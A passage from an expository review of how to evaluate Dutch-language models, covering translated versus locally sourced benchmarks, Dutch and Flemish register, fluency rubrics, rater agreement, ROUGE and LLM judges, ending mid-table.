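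A later study fits this estimate. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models separately on equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic MMLU questions, in English and in translations into five Nordic and Baltic languages. Tau between the two rankings was 0.91 to 0.94 in every language. Models that know American law also tend to know algebra, so dropping the sensitive questions barely changes the ranking. Testing whether a model knows the Netherlands or Flanders would still require writing questions about them.

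### Questions from local sources

Hupkes and Bogoychev built *MultiLoKo*, a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, including Dutch. For each language, they took passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages, had annotators rate how local each topic was, from a town's radio station to a global brand, and discarded internationally famous topics. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language, each with one short answer, and a question stayed only if two other people gave the same answer. Translators translated the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions from those languages into English.

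The comparison that matters here is what Hupkes and Bogoychev call the Locality Effect:

```
Locality Effect = score on translated English questions − score on local questions
```

If a translated test were a good substitute, the effect would be near zero in each language. For GPT-4o it ranged from −22 to +14 percentage points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash from −21 to +15, and for Llama 3.1 405B from −13 to +17. The average over all languages was under one point for each of these models, because the positive and negative effects cancelled out. (The paper explains the sign in two opposite ways, so the size of the effects is more certain than their direction.)

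These numbers also depend on how hard the questions are. The local questions differ from the translated ones, and some groups of writers may have written easier ones. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect this for Tagalog, which had the second-highest average score of all the languages. A large effect in one language can therefore mean that the translated test misjudges the models, that the local questions are unusually easy or hard, or both.

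The 11 models ranked in the same order on local and translated questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that a translated test can be acceptable for comparing models but not for deciding which languages need more work. They chart the effect for each language but don't discuss Dutch separately.

A second result supports asking about Dutch topics in Dutch. The best three models scored 3 to 6 points higher, on average, on local questions in the local language than on the same questions in English. Of the questions a model answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, even the best models answered fewer than half correctly in both. A developer can't assume that a model will give a fact in Dutch because it gives it in English, or the reverse.

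According to Thellmann and colleagues, the meta-analysis *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on localised benchmarks agree better with human preferences than scores on translated ones. They add that it doesn't control for the general strength of the models, which could account for part of the difference. People also prefer replies for many reasons, such as correctness, length and tone. The closer agreement could come from better Dutch, better facts or both, so the result doesn't show that localised tests measure fluency.

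INCLUDE, which Barth and Rehm describe, uses another local source. Its 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages come from exams in the places where people speak those languages. Barth and Rehm contrast this with the labels in Global MMLU, which only identify the American bias in a test. Local exams replace that bias with one towards the right country, which is desirable in a test of Dutch knowledge.

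### Seven native tests and translated MMLU

If translated tests and local ones ranked models identically, there would be little reason to pay for local ones. *Gold vs. Translation* is the most careful attempt to check this. It asks about proxy validity, meaning whether the score on one test can stand in for the score on another. Thellmann and colleagues paired translated MMLU with native tests in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish:

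- Skolprov: the Swedish university entrance exam and licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists
- Exam-ET: official Estonian school exams
- INCLUDE: its Estonian and Lithuanian parts, as two separate pairings
- NRK-Quiz: quiz questions from the Norwegian public broadcaster
- DanishCitizenTest: the official Danish exams for citizenship and residence permits
- SwedishFacts: questions about people and events specific to Sweden

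DeepL had translated the MMLU questions, about 2,800 per language. All 29 models were open and chat-trained, and they ranged from 0.4 to 123 billion parameters.

High agreement between two tests can be misleading, because large models beat small ones on nearly everything. In this set, 154 of the 406 possible pairs match one of the seven smallest models, all under 2 billion parameters, with a larger one. Almost any test will put most of those pairs in the right order. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the translated score adds information to what one could already predict from a model's size and its command of the language. For command of the language they used Belebele, the reading comprehension test, in the same language. They fitted two regressions for each pairing:

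```
baseline:  native score = a + b1 × log(size) + b2 × Belebele
extended:  native score = a + b1 × log(size) + b2 × Belebele + b3 × translated MMLU

increase in R² = R² of extended − R² of baseline
```

In a regression for the Swedish exams, model size and Belebele scores accounted for 85.6% of the variation between models (R² = 0.856). Adding translated MMLU scores raised this to 98.4%.

The increase in R² is hard to compare across pairings because a high baseline leaves little room for improvement. The fifth column of the table therefore divides the increase by 1 minus the baseline R², which gives the share of the remaining variation that translated MMLU explains. GPT-5.2 produced the labels in the second column. It agreed with the majority of three professional annotators on 90.6% of a sample of 500 questions and leaned towards calling questions sensitive.

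| Native test | Culturally sensitive | Tau | Increase in R² | Share of leftover explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 14% | 0.89 | 0.128 | 89% | robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 45% | 0.88 | 0.024 | 53% | robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 69% | 0.87 | 0.076 | 69% | robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 86% | 0.85 | 0.041 | 62% | robust |
| DanishCitizenTest | 95% | 0.82 | 0.009 | 18% | marginal |
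| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 17% | 0.72 | 0.059 | 32% | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 0.035 | 5% | null |

"Robust" means that translated MMLU made a statistically significant contribution, that resampling the models didn't bring its coefficient down to zero, and that the contribution stayed significant when the researchers left out any one of the 17 model families. The two marginal pairings were significant with all models included but failed at least one of the other checks. The Danish result, for instance, stopped being significant when the researchers left out any one of the Llama, Qwen or Cohere families. For SwedishFacts, translated MMLU made no significant contribution (p = 0.242).

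A tau of 0.89 means that the Swedish exams and translated MMLU order roughly 22 of the 406 pairs of models differently. SwedishFacts, with a tau of 0.51, orders roughly 100 pairs differently from translated MMLU.

The Swedish exam result makes sense given what the exams cover. Of the 545 questions, 340 come from the medical licensing exams and 125 from a maths and physics test. Anatomy and algebra don't vary by country, and MMLU has many questions on both. A developer could probably learn a good deal from translated MMLU about how models would do on a Dutch medical exam. But although the Swedish exams and translated MMLU agreed on the top five models, they shared only one of the top three. A developer who wants the single best model rather than a shortlist would still need the exam itself.

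Thellmann and colleagues describe a gradient in which a translated test works well when the native test covers similar subjects and less well when it covers local facts. Seven pairings are weak evidence for a gradient, and the share of sensitive questions doesn't consistently predict the result. In NRK-Quiz, 86% of the questions are sensitive, yet the result is still robust. Only 17% of the Estonian INCLUDE questions are sensitive, but the evidence is marginal, possibly because that test has just 224 questions.

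Six of the seven pairings remained significant when Thellmann and colleagues added each model's English MMLU score as a third control, which accounts for the possibility that translated MMLU only reflects how well a model knows MMLU in English. The seventh, SwedishFacts, came closer to significance (p = 0.092) but didn't reach it.

### SwedishFacts and the open-ended format

SwedishFacts has the most local content of the native tests, and it is the only one in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing one. Either difference could explain why translated MMLU, itself a multiple-choice test, predicts SwedishFacts scores so poorly. Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two.

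*MultiLoKo* shows that an open format can strongly affect scores for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Its software counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches one on a list. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.7% and the chat version 2.5%. The chat version can't have lost most of the base version's knowledge. Only the base models saw five worked examples in their prompts, and Hupkes and Bogoychev found that chat models often replied with a full sentence or refused to answer, which the software counted as wrong. If some of the 29 models did the same on SwedishFacts, their scores would depend partly on how briefly they answered.

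Thellmann and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that content matters by itself. DanishCitizenTest is multiple choice and almost as local as SwedishFacts, and translated MMLU explained only 18% of the leftover variation in its scores. They also drew a trend line through the six multiple-choice tests, and SwedishFacts fell close to it. But the trend is not statistically significant with six points, and the baseline for the Danish test was already 0.951, which left little for MMLU to explain.

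Two more tests would show whether translated MMLU predicts SwedishFacts poorly because of the format or the local content. One would give the SwedishFacts questions four options each, and the other would be an open-ended Swedish test of general knowledge. If translated MMLU predicted the multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts well, the format would be the cause. If it failed there too but predicted the general open-ended test, the cause would be the local content. The answer matters for Dutch because writing questions about the Netherlands and changing the answer format are separate jobs.

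The study doesn't cover Dutch, so its figures may not apply to it. Its 29 models also vary far more in size than the models Dutch developers usually compare. Among models of similar size, such as GEITje and Mistral, agreement between translated and native tests is likely to be lower than the taus in the table.

### Dutch knowledge in Dutch tests

Dutch benchmark suites test very little local knowledge. Even in the word puzzles of *The Shared Word*, fewer than one clue in ten refers to something specifically Dutch. Native tests elsewhere suggest obvious sources for Dutch ones. The Netherlands has national school exams and a civic integration exam whose section on Dutch society resembles the Danish citizenship test. Samson and colleagues call for tests based on Dutch educational materials, national exams and government sources.

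Their own advisory board of seven Amsterdam city staff rated ten values for choosing a language model. Inclusion and factual accuracy ranked highest, while knowledge of Dutch culture and knowledge of the city's own data ranked lowest. The board saw cultural knowledge as less urgent, but not irrelevant. Still, a civil servant who wants a clear letter about a parking permit may care more about the wording than about whether the model knows Dutch painters.

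### Register and idiom

Culture and fluency overlap most in register. Besides choosing between the polite *u* and the informal *je*, a Dutch writer has to know when to use *jij*, which carries emphasis, like a stressed "you" in English. The following sentences, constructed like all the Dutch examples below, say the same thing:

- *Als jij jouw paspoort verliest, moet jij de gemeente bellen.*
- *Als je je paspoort verliest, moet je de gemeente bellen.*

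Both sentences mean "If you lose your passport, you have to call the municipality", and both are grammatical, but the version with *jij* sounds as if someone else had already called. A writer needs to know the grammar, the relationship between sender and reader, and what Dutch organisations usually do. This is knowledge of a culture, though not the kind of local fact a quiz would test.

The Dutch idiom *Nu komt de aap uit de mouw* ("Now the monkey comes out of the sleeve") means that someone's real intention has become clear. A multiple-choice test can easily check whether a model knows this meaning, but not whether the model would use the idiom in a newspaper column and leave it out of a letter of condolence.

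Existing tests of local knowledge hardly touch this overlap. The annotation scheme that Thellmann and colleagues took from Global MMLU has a label for dialect, which includes slang and idioms. GPT-5.2 gave it to 105 of the 8,477 questions in the seven native sets, and 98 of those were in NRK-Quiz. The main exception to the lack of language questions is Exam-ET, where 484 of the 1,614 questions come from exams in Estonian as a second language, but those are also multiple choice. In Global MMLU itself, the dialect label describes the English wording, so it provides no information about the Dutch.

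### Dutch in the Netherlands and in Flanders

A test maker who wants local Dutch also has to decide which regional variety to use. *Ik heb de frigo gekuist* is everyday Flemish for "I cleaned the fridge". Someone from Utrecht would say *Ik heb de koelkast schoongemaakt*, and knows *kuisen* mainly as a word for censoring a text. A rater from Utrecht could therefore mark down a fluent text because it uses Flemish words.

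The regional meaning of an ordinary word can change the right answer to a test question. In the Netherlands *lopen* usually means "to walk", while in Flanders it often means "to run". A reading question that asks whether someone who *loopt* to the station is in a hurry could therefore have a different correct answer in each place.

Register also differs between Flanders and the Netherlands. In Flanders, *u* is both the polite form and the object form of the informal *ge*, so people say *Ik zie u graag* ("I love you") to a partner. Software that treats every *u* as formal would misread that sentence. *Ge* is normal in Flemish conversation but would look archaic or biblical in a chat with someone from The Hague.

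The correct answer to a factual question can also depend on the country. The head of government is the *minister-president* in the Netherlands and the *eerste minister* in Belgium. Primary school lasts longer in the Netherlands because it includes two years that Flemish children spend in *kleuteronderwijs*. Hupkes and Bogoychev note that Dutch, among other languages, covers several cultures, that they didn't control for this, and that their data probably mixes them. Singh and colleagues leave dialects out of Global MMLU.

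A mixed test can still be useful, but its average may hide that a model writes well for one country and poorly for the other. Test makers could record whether each item is Dutch, Flemish or common to both, and where each rater comes from, then report separate scores for the Netherlands and Flanders. The raters' origin matters because people from different regions may object to different words. When translators marked machine-written news for Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux, the headlines came from a Flemish broadcaster, and raters from Amsterdam might have marked other words.

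### Knowing the facts and writing them well

Outside this overlap, a model can have local knowledge without fluency and fluency without local knowledge. Suppose someone asks when the last Elfstedentocht took place. This is a skating race of about 200 kilometres past eleven Frisian cities, and the organisers have not been able to hold it since 1997. Here are two possible answers:

- *De laatste Elfstedentocht nam plaats in 1997.*
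- *De laatste Elfstedentocht vond plaats in 1986.*

The answer with 1997 has the right year, but it uses *nam plaats*, which literally translates "took place" and means "sat down" in Dutch. The answer with 1986 is in perfect Dutch but has the wrong year. A test of local knowledge should reward 1997, and a fluency test should reward *vond plaats*.

The Amsterdam results show a similar split, although the evidence is weak. On a 1-to-5 scale, GEITje 7B Ultra got 1 for factual knowledge, 5 for simplifying Dutch texts and 4 for summarising them. Fietje 2 got 1, 4 and 4 on the same tasks. GPT-5 got 4 for knowledge but only 2 for summaries. The knowledge questions came from translated tests, the writing was scored automatically, and nearly every model got a 4 for simplification. The results therefore don't establish that GEITje writes better Dutch than GPT-5.

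Localisation is worth doing for its own sake. A public service that gives Dutch citizens American answers would be useless however well it writes, and the Nordic and Baltic results suggest that translated MMLU may miss such failures. But localisation only fixes the content of the questions, and it is the scoring that hides fluency. A multiple-choice test about Dutch law, history and schools could still give the same mark to a model that writes *nam plaats* and one that writes *vond plaats*.

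## Measuring fluency directly

A test can only score *nam plaats* and *vond plaats* differently if the model writes the sentence and a person or a program judges it. Native speakers are the obvious judges, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers have also tried several kinds of software.

### Scoring texts from 1 to 5

Human raters commonly score each text on a five-point scale. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) warn in *Natural Language Generation*, an overview of the field, that researchers use terms like "fluency" inconsistently. A score therefore means little without a rubric describing what each number stands for.

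*Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) has a rubric for fluency alone. Native speakers rated 810 generated texts per language, and the five levels amount to this:

1. The text is largely unintelligible, in another language, or just an error message.
2. A reader can mostly work out the meaning, despite frequent mistakes.
3. The meaning is clear, but there are some grammatical errors or awkward constructions.
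4. The grammar is correct and the wording only slightly unnatural.
5. The text reads as if a proficient native speaker wrote it.

This rubric fits the definition of fluency well, though it doesn't mention register. But grammatical Dutch that sounds translated gets a 4 and native-sounding Dutch gets a 5, so most of the difference that matters for good models is covered by a single point.

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a study of 47 language varieties by Meta researchers, used a more demanding rubric. The study includes Dutch, but only as written in the Netherlands. A text with plain sentences and no major grammatical errors gets a 3. Higher scores require varied sentences and sophisticated word choice, and the descriptions of both 4 and 5 mention bullet points.

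Suppose a town hall sends this message: *Uw paspoort ligt klaar. U kunt het ophalen bij de balie.* ("Your passport is ready. You can collect it at the desk.") A Dutch civil servant would write this, so it deserves a 5 on the first rubric. On the MENLO rubric it would probably get a 3 or a 4, because the sentences are short and simple. The MENLO score partly measures how polished an answer is, and nothing in the rubric mentions phrases that sound translated.

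Native speakers translated and adapted MENLO's prompts from English templates. One fluency prompt is about the single change the reader would make to their country's education system. Models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote two answers to each prompt, and at least three native speakers from the region rated both. The fluency part has 23,556 ratings of answers to 1,820 prompts, or about 39 prompts per language variety.

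The raters agreed well on fluency, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 over all languages and 0.81 for Dutch. In a pilot, the researchers couldn't agree reliably among themselves about tone in languages they spoke, so they rewrote the guidelines, tested annotators before hiring them, and trained one or two experts per language to give feedback.

The same study also reports that 82% of pairs of fluency ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale, while 18% differed by two points or more. That is hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.82, because the scores averaged 4.01 with a standard deviation of only 1.11. The true agreement may be somewhat lower than the alpha suggests.

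### Agreement beyond chance

Many studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters. Like alpha, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Suppose two people each sort the same 100 Dutch texts into fluent and not fluent:

| | B: fluent | B: not fluent |
|---|---|---|
| **A: fluent** | 60 | 15 |
| **A: not fluent** | 10 | 15 |

They agree on 75 texts. But A calls 75 texts fluent and B calls 70 fluent, so they would often agree even if they decided at random:

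```
observed agreement = (60 + 15) / 100 = 0.75
chance agreement   = 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)
      = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60)
      = 0.375
```

Chung and Freienthal (2026) report similar values in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*. Three native Estonian speakers rated 100 customer-support conversations written by language models. Kappa was 0.39 for coherence (whether the conversation makes sense) and 0.32 for fluency, which Chung and Freienthal call fair to moderate.

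Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most texts, if most of the texts fall into one category. The Estonian raters called 84% of the conversations coherent, so two of them would agree about 73% of the time by chance. Their kappa of 0.39 therefore means that they agreed on roughly 84% of the conversations. Dutch raters will have the same problem as models improve. If two raters each call 94 out of 100 texts fluent and agree on 92, kappa is only 0.29.

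The written comments were more informative than the numbers. The Estonian raters found the conversations logical but unnatural, with an overly formal tone and expressions that seemed translated from English. One rater compared the writer to a learner at B2, an upper-intermediate level.

### Choosing the better of two texts

Many people find it easier to say which of two texts reads better than to score each one. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* used pairwise comparisons to evaluate fluency in Norwegian for Mistral Nemo and two Norwegian models, one tuned on translated data and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each model answered the same 100 prompts, which gave 300 pairs of answers. Five master's students, all native speakers, decided for every pair whether one answer was more fluent or both were equal.

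The guidelines tell annotators to ignore facts, completeness, creativity and length. They list the kinds of errors to look for, including two that would suit Dutch just as well:

- Compounds written as separate words, as in *kaffe kopp* for *kaffekopp* ("coffee cup"). The Dutch equivalent is *koffie kopje* for *koffiekopje*.
- Literal translations from English, such as *stå opp for seg selv* for "stand up for yourself".

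An answer that is even partly in another language automatically loses to one in Norwegian. Before starting, the annotators practised on ten examples and discussed their disagreements at a seminar.

Counting a tie as half a win, the model trained by reinforcement learning won 67.5% of its comparisons with the model tuned on translations and 91.8% of those with Mistral Nemo. Annotators rated the two Norwegian models' answers equal in a third of their comparisons. When an annotator preferred one answer, the choice matched the group's consensus 83.2% of the time.

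This kind of comparison quickly gets expensive because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models. Each annotator needed 15 to 20 hours, at 236 Norwegian kroner an hour, so comparing three models cost 17,700 to 23,600 kroner in wages, or very roughly €1,500 to €2,000. That is cheap for a research project, but the 14 models in the Fietje paper form 91 pairs. With 100 prompts, each annotator would have to make 9,100 comparisons, which would take 455 to 610 hours at the Norwegian pace. Researchers can instead compare some of the pairs and estimate the rest, but this makes the results less certain.

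A pairwise result also shows only which text is better. If both models write stiff Dutch, one of them still wins.

Error annotation fills that gap, because the annotator marks every problem and sorts it by type, as the translators did with the Dutch news articles. A developer can then see, for example, that a model invents words but gets word order right. Error annotation is also the most laborious method and depends the most on how strict each annotator is. Van Miltenburg and Lin note that even simpler human evaluations don't always give the same result when researchers repeat them.

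### Overlap with a reference text

Summarisation tests such as EuroEval's WikiLingua-nl provide a reference summary for each article, and software compares the model's summary with it.

The best-known formulas are the ROUGE scores. BSC's *Metrics Explanation*, a page from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center for a summarisation competition, defines three of them. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though other words may come in between. All three use the same calculation:

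```
ROUGE (F1) = 2 × shared units / (units in the model's text + units in the reference)
```

Suppose the reference is *De gemeente heeft besloten om de brug volgend jaar te vervangen* ("The municipality has decided to replace the bridge next year"). Two models write these constructed sentences:

- Model 1: *De gemeente heeft besloten om te vervangen de brug volgend jaar.*
- Model 2: *Volgend jaar komt er een nieuwe brug, zo heeft de gemeente besloten.*

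Model 1 uses English word order, which is a bad mistake, because *te vervangen* has to come last. Model 2's sentence ("There will be a new bridge next year, the municipality has decided") could come straight from a local newspaper. These are the scores:

| Measure | Model 1 (faulty) | Model 2 (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 22/22 = 1.00 | 14/23 = 0.61 |
| ROUGE-2 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 4/21 = 0.19 |
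| ROUGE-L | 18/22 = 0.82 | 6/23 = 0.26 |

Model 1 scores highest on all three measures, with a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it uses exactly the same words as the reference. Longer texts and several references per article would reduce this effect, but many data sets provide only one reference. NLP-progress' *Summarization* page, which tracks results in the field, warns that ROUGE assesses only content selection, not fluency or grammar.

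Word overlap also works worse in some languages than in others. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty point out in *Beyond N-Grams* that these formulas count whole words, which causes trouble in languages that build long words from many parts or allow flexible word order. Dutch compounds cause a milder version of the same problem. *Fietsenstalling* and *stalling voor fietsen* both mean "bicycle parking" but share no whole word.

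BERTScore avoids some of this by comparing meaning. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and the score reflects how closely these numbers match between the two texts. A synonym scores nearly as high as the original word, so Model 2 would do better. But Model 1's faulty sentence means the same as the reference, so it could still score high.

If the reference text is itself a translation, as in the Amsterdam summarisation test, a model whose Dutch sounds translated could share more words with it than a model that writes the way Dutch journalists do. In *Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization*, Forde, Zhang and colleagues criticise researchers for using reference-based measures indiscriminately across languages, although the evidence that these measures match human ratings comes mainly from English.

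### Language models as judges

An LLM judge follows instructions in a prompt to score a text or pick the better of two. It is fast and cheap, and it can apply any criterion that can be described in a prompt. What it measures depends on the criteria it is given, and the best-known Dutch example doesn't include fluency among them.

Meeus, Rathé and colleagues (2024) introduced ChocoLlama-Bench in *ChocoLlama* because they had found that the translated multiple-choice tests may not show how fluently a model writes Dutch. The benchmark has 30 Dutch prompts on reasoning, comprehension and writing, with follow-up questions that bring the total to 56 turns. GPT-4o compares two models' answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The only language requirement is that the winning answer must be in Dutch.

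That requirement alone can decide a comparison. A version of Llama 2 with extra Dutch training beat the original, which had answered mostly in English, in 44 of 56 turns. Choosing the right language is a basic part of writing Dutch, but the result doesn't show how good the Dutch was.

The Llama 3 results reverse the order from the multiple-choice tests. On the four translated tests, the Dutch-adapted ChocoLlama averaged 0.53 and Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct 0.51. On ChocoLlama-Bench, GPT-4o preferred Meta's model in 27 turns and ChocoLlama in 9, with 20 ties. Meeus and colleagues consider their own benchmark the more reliable of the two. But Meta's lead came mostly from reasoning and comprehension. On the writing prompts, Meta's model won 8 turns and ChocoLlama 4, with 12 ties, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is therefore good evidence that multiple-choice scores don't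 predict which model gives better answers, but weak evidence about fluency.

Other researchers do ask their judges about language. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tells the judge to ignore facts and relevance and rate only language quality, from 0 (word salad) to 4 (natural and idiomatic). *ALBA* (2026), a benchmark for European Portuguese, includes linguistic quality in a rubric written by experts. It also compared combinations of judge models, prompt languages and worked examples, and used the one that best matched human ratings. ChocoLlama-Bench could adopt both ideas without new test prompts.

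A judge told to assess fluency may still reward something else. Whitehouse and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4.1 grades two posts that ask for donations for a sick dog. It found no grammatical errors in either post but gave one a 4 and the other a 5. One reason it gave for the lower grade was a lack of "emotional depth", which a text doesn't need in order to be fluent.

MENLO also measures how often model judges reach the same verdict as people across its four qualities, which are fluency, tone, local tone and local facts. The verdict can be that the first answer is better, that the second is better, or that they are equal. GPT-4.1 matched the human verdict in 42% of cases when it graded each answer separately and in 59% when it saw both together. On Dutch, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 63% to 71% after training on MENLO's human ratings. But the percentages imply only 38 Dutch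 test pairs, so the improvement amounts to three pairs.

Judges can also exaggerate progress. Whitehouse and colleagues used a judge's scores to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. People rated its answers in ten languages, not including Dutch, 0.36 points higher on the five-point scale after training. Even the most conservative judge, which the team had trained on human ratings, estimated a gain of 0.86 in the same languages. The researchers suspect judges favour a "stylistic caricature" of native writing.

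In other studies, judges have been too strict. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), people and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated how 19 models handled figurative expressions in Moroccan Arabic. Agreement among the human raters had an alpha of 0.57. Gemini gave 13 of the models lower scores than people did, even though it had a reference answer. A Dutch developer therefore can't correct a judge's scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

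### Judges in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Chung and Freienthal tested whether a judge works equally well across related languages. Six models wrote customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from identical specifications, and GPT-5 mini scored 100 conversations per model in each language. If the judge does work equally well in all three, it should rank the models in about the same order in each.

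The six models ranked in a similar order across languages for fluency, grammar and readability. For each of these measures, Kendall's tau between any two languages was at least 0.70, and only one to three of the 15 pairs of models changed places. The coherence rankings were not consistent across languages, with a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian.

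Chung and Freienthal conclude that judges can compare grammar, readability and fluency across languages but need separate calibration for coherence. The coherence finding may be partly due to the scale. In all three languages, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 2.97 and 2.99 out of 3 for coherence, so a tiny difference could reverse their ranking.

The stable order for fluency is reassuring, but it may not be the right one. A judge that overlooks translated-sounding phrases in all three languages would also be consistent. The six models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, a range wide enough that most judges could put them in roughly the right order. Human ratings exist only for Estonian, and the judge's scores matched them imperfectly. Changing the language of the instructions from English to Estonian made almost no difference, and six different judge models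 gave nearly identical scores on the Finnish conversations, but judges that agree may all miss the same problems.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used such judges. Most relied on a single judge, and many trusted its verdicts too readily. It also lists biases known from English, where judges favour longer answers and their own output, and are influenced by the order of the answers.

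Model judges' preference for their own output may affect Dutch results. Developers tuned GEITje Ultra and ChocoLlama largely on text from OpenAI's models, and ChocoLlama-Bench then used another OpenAI model to judge them. The bias can't have been decisive, since ChocoLlama still lost to Llama 3 Instruct, but nobody has measured it for Dutch.

Evaluations are also hard to repeat. According to *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), small changes to the prompt can alter a judge's scores, and companies frequently update the commercial models that most researchers use. A score from last year may be impossible to reproduce.

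### Scorers trained on pairs of texts

A developer can also train a model for the single task of scoring fluency. The Norwegian researchers did this by adding an output to an existing Norwegian language model, so that it gives any text one number, r. They trained it on pairs in which one text was better than the other:

```
P(text A is more fluent than text B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

training minimises: −log σ(r(better text) − r(worse text))
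```

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. If two texts get the same score, the predicted chance is 50%. The further one text scores above the other, the closer its predicted chance gets to 100%.

The pairs came from two sources, neither of which required new human ratings. The first was a collection of essays by people learning Norwegian, in which the original sentence is the worse text and the teacher-style correction the better one. For the second, software translated good Norwegian sentences into English and back, and the round-trip version counted as worse. The scorer learns about grammar from the essays, and about odd word choices and traces of translation from the round trips. It resembles the classifiers for translated German and Spanish, but it gives a grade instead of a label.

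The average scores were 2.47 for the model trained by reinforcement learning, 1.94 for the one tuned on translations and 0.76 for Mistral Nemo. That is the same order as in the human comparisons. Putting the scores into the formula gives a rough prediction of who should win how often:

| Comparison | Predicted from the scores | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against translated data | 63% | 67.5% |
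| Reinforcement learning against Mistral Nemo | 85% | 91.8% |
| Translated data against Mistral Nemo | 76% | 87.5% |

The human gaps are wider, probably in part because a majority vote among five people magnifies a slight preference. On individual pairs, the scorer agreed with the annotators' consensus 85.5% of the time, a little more often than the annotators did.

This is an impressive result for a scorer trained without any of the annotators' judgements. But the check covers only three models, and two of them were built from the same Norwegian base model as the scorer, which might score their phrasing too highly. The annotators also ranked those two highest, so this bias can't explain the order, though it could inflate the scores.

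A scorer with wider coverage shows how much the choice of training pairs matters. *MTQ-Eval* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2025) trained judges for 115 languages. The good texts were Belebele passages, and the bad texts were the same passages with three to six words swapped by software. A judge learns from these pairs to recognise scrambled sentences, the same artificial error as in ScaLA. Its training data contains no translated-sounding passage labelled as bad, because the good passages are themselves translations. Even on the task it was trained for, the best version scored only 0.26, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

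In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained small scorers called OmniScore on about 564,000 GPT-4.1-labelled examples in 107 languages. They built these because LLM judges are expensive and sensitive to the prompt, while a small scorer always gives the same text the same score. OmniScore rates informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. Clarity is closest to fluency, but its definition also covers structure and brevity. The human ratings used to check OmniScore cover six languages, none of them Dutch.

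A Dutch version of the Norwegian scorer looks feasible. It would need a Dutch language model, a collection of learner texts with corrections, and well-written Dutch sentences to run through translation software. It would also need several hundred human comparisons to check it on Dutch text from different model families.

### Comprehension without fluency

With a fluency scorer, the Norwegian researchers could also check whether models that understand a language well write it well. They tested eight multilingual models in three ways:

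- Comprehension: NorQuAD, a reading test by Norwegian speakers in which models answer in their own words and another model checks the answers against the key.
- Writing tasks: rewriting and summarising, scored by how often Llama 3.3 70B, as judge, prefers the result to that of Llama 3.1 8B.
- Fluency: the trained scorer, with scores converted to percentages.

| Model | Comprehension | Writing tasks | Fluency |
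|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.0 | 75.2 | 50.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91.7 | 59.9 | 43.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 20.2 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 57.7 | 84.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 90.0 | 70.4 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.6 | 43.5 | 39.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.5 | 29.7 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 50.0 | 62.8 |

Qwen 2.5 72B ranked first in comprehension and sixth in fluency. The eight models form 28 pairs, and 14 of those pairs are in opposite order in the two rankings, so Kendall's tau is 0. Someone who chose between two of these models by their comprehension scores would have picked the more fluent one half the time.

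The writing tasks were no better a guide to fluency, with a tau of −0.07. Qwen 2.5 72B came first on those too, so a benchmark can make models write, use an LLM judge, and still rank a model with poor Norwegian first. This supports the concern about ChocoLlama-Bench, whose judge also scores mainly content.

This is the clearest evidence so far that comprehension and fluency can diverge, stronger than the comparison of Zephyr and GEITje because it covers more models. The comprehension scores span less than six points, though, so some of the ranking may be due to chance. The fluency gaps are much larger. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B are more than 30 points apart, while Mistral Nemo's fluency score differed by only two points between runs (65 and 67). A more serious limitation is that nobody rated the Qwen models' Norwegian by hand, and the scorer might penalise them for something Norwegians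 would accept.

Comprehension is a better guide to fluency within a model family than across families. The larger Qwen and Llama models beat the smaller ones on both measures, and both larger Mistral models beat Mistral Nemo. A developer can probably rely on a comprehension test to choose between two sizes of one model, but not to choose between Qwen and Llama. The models date from 2024, and newer versions may have closed the gap.

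### Cost, noise and comparability

Each method has a different weakness:

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Languages | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
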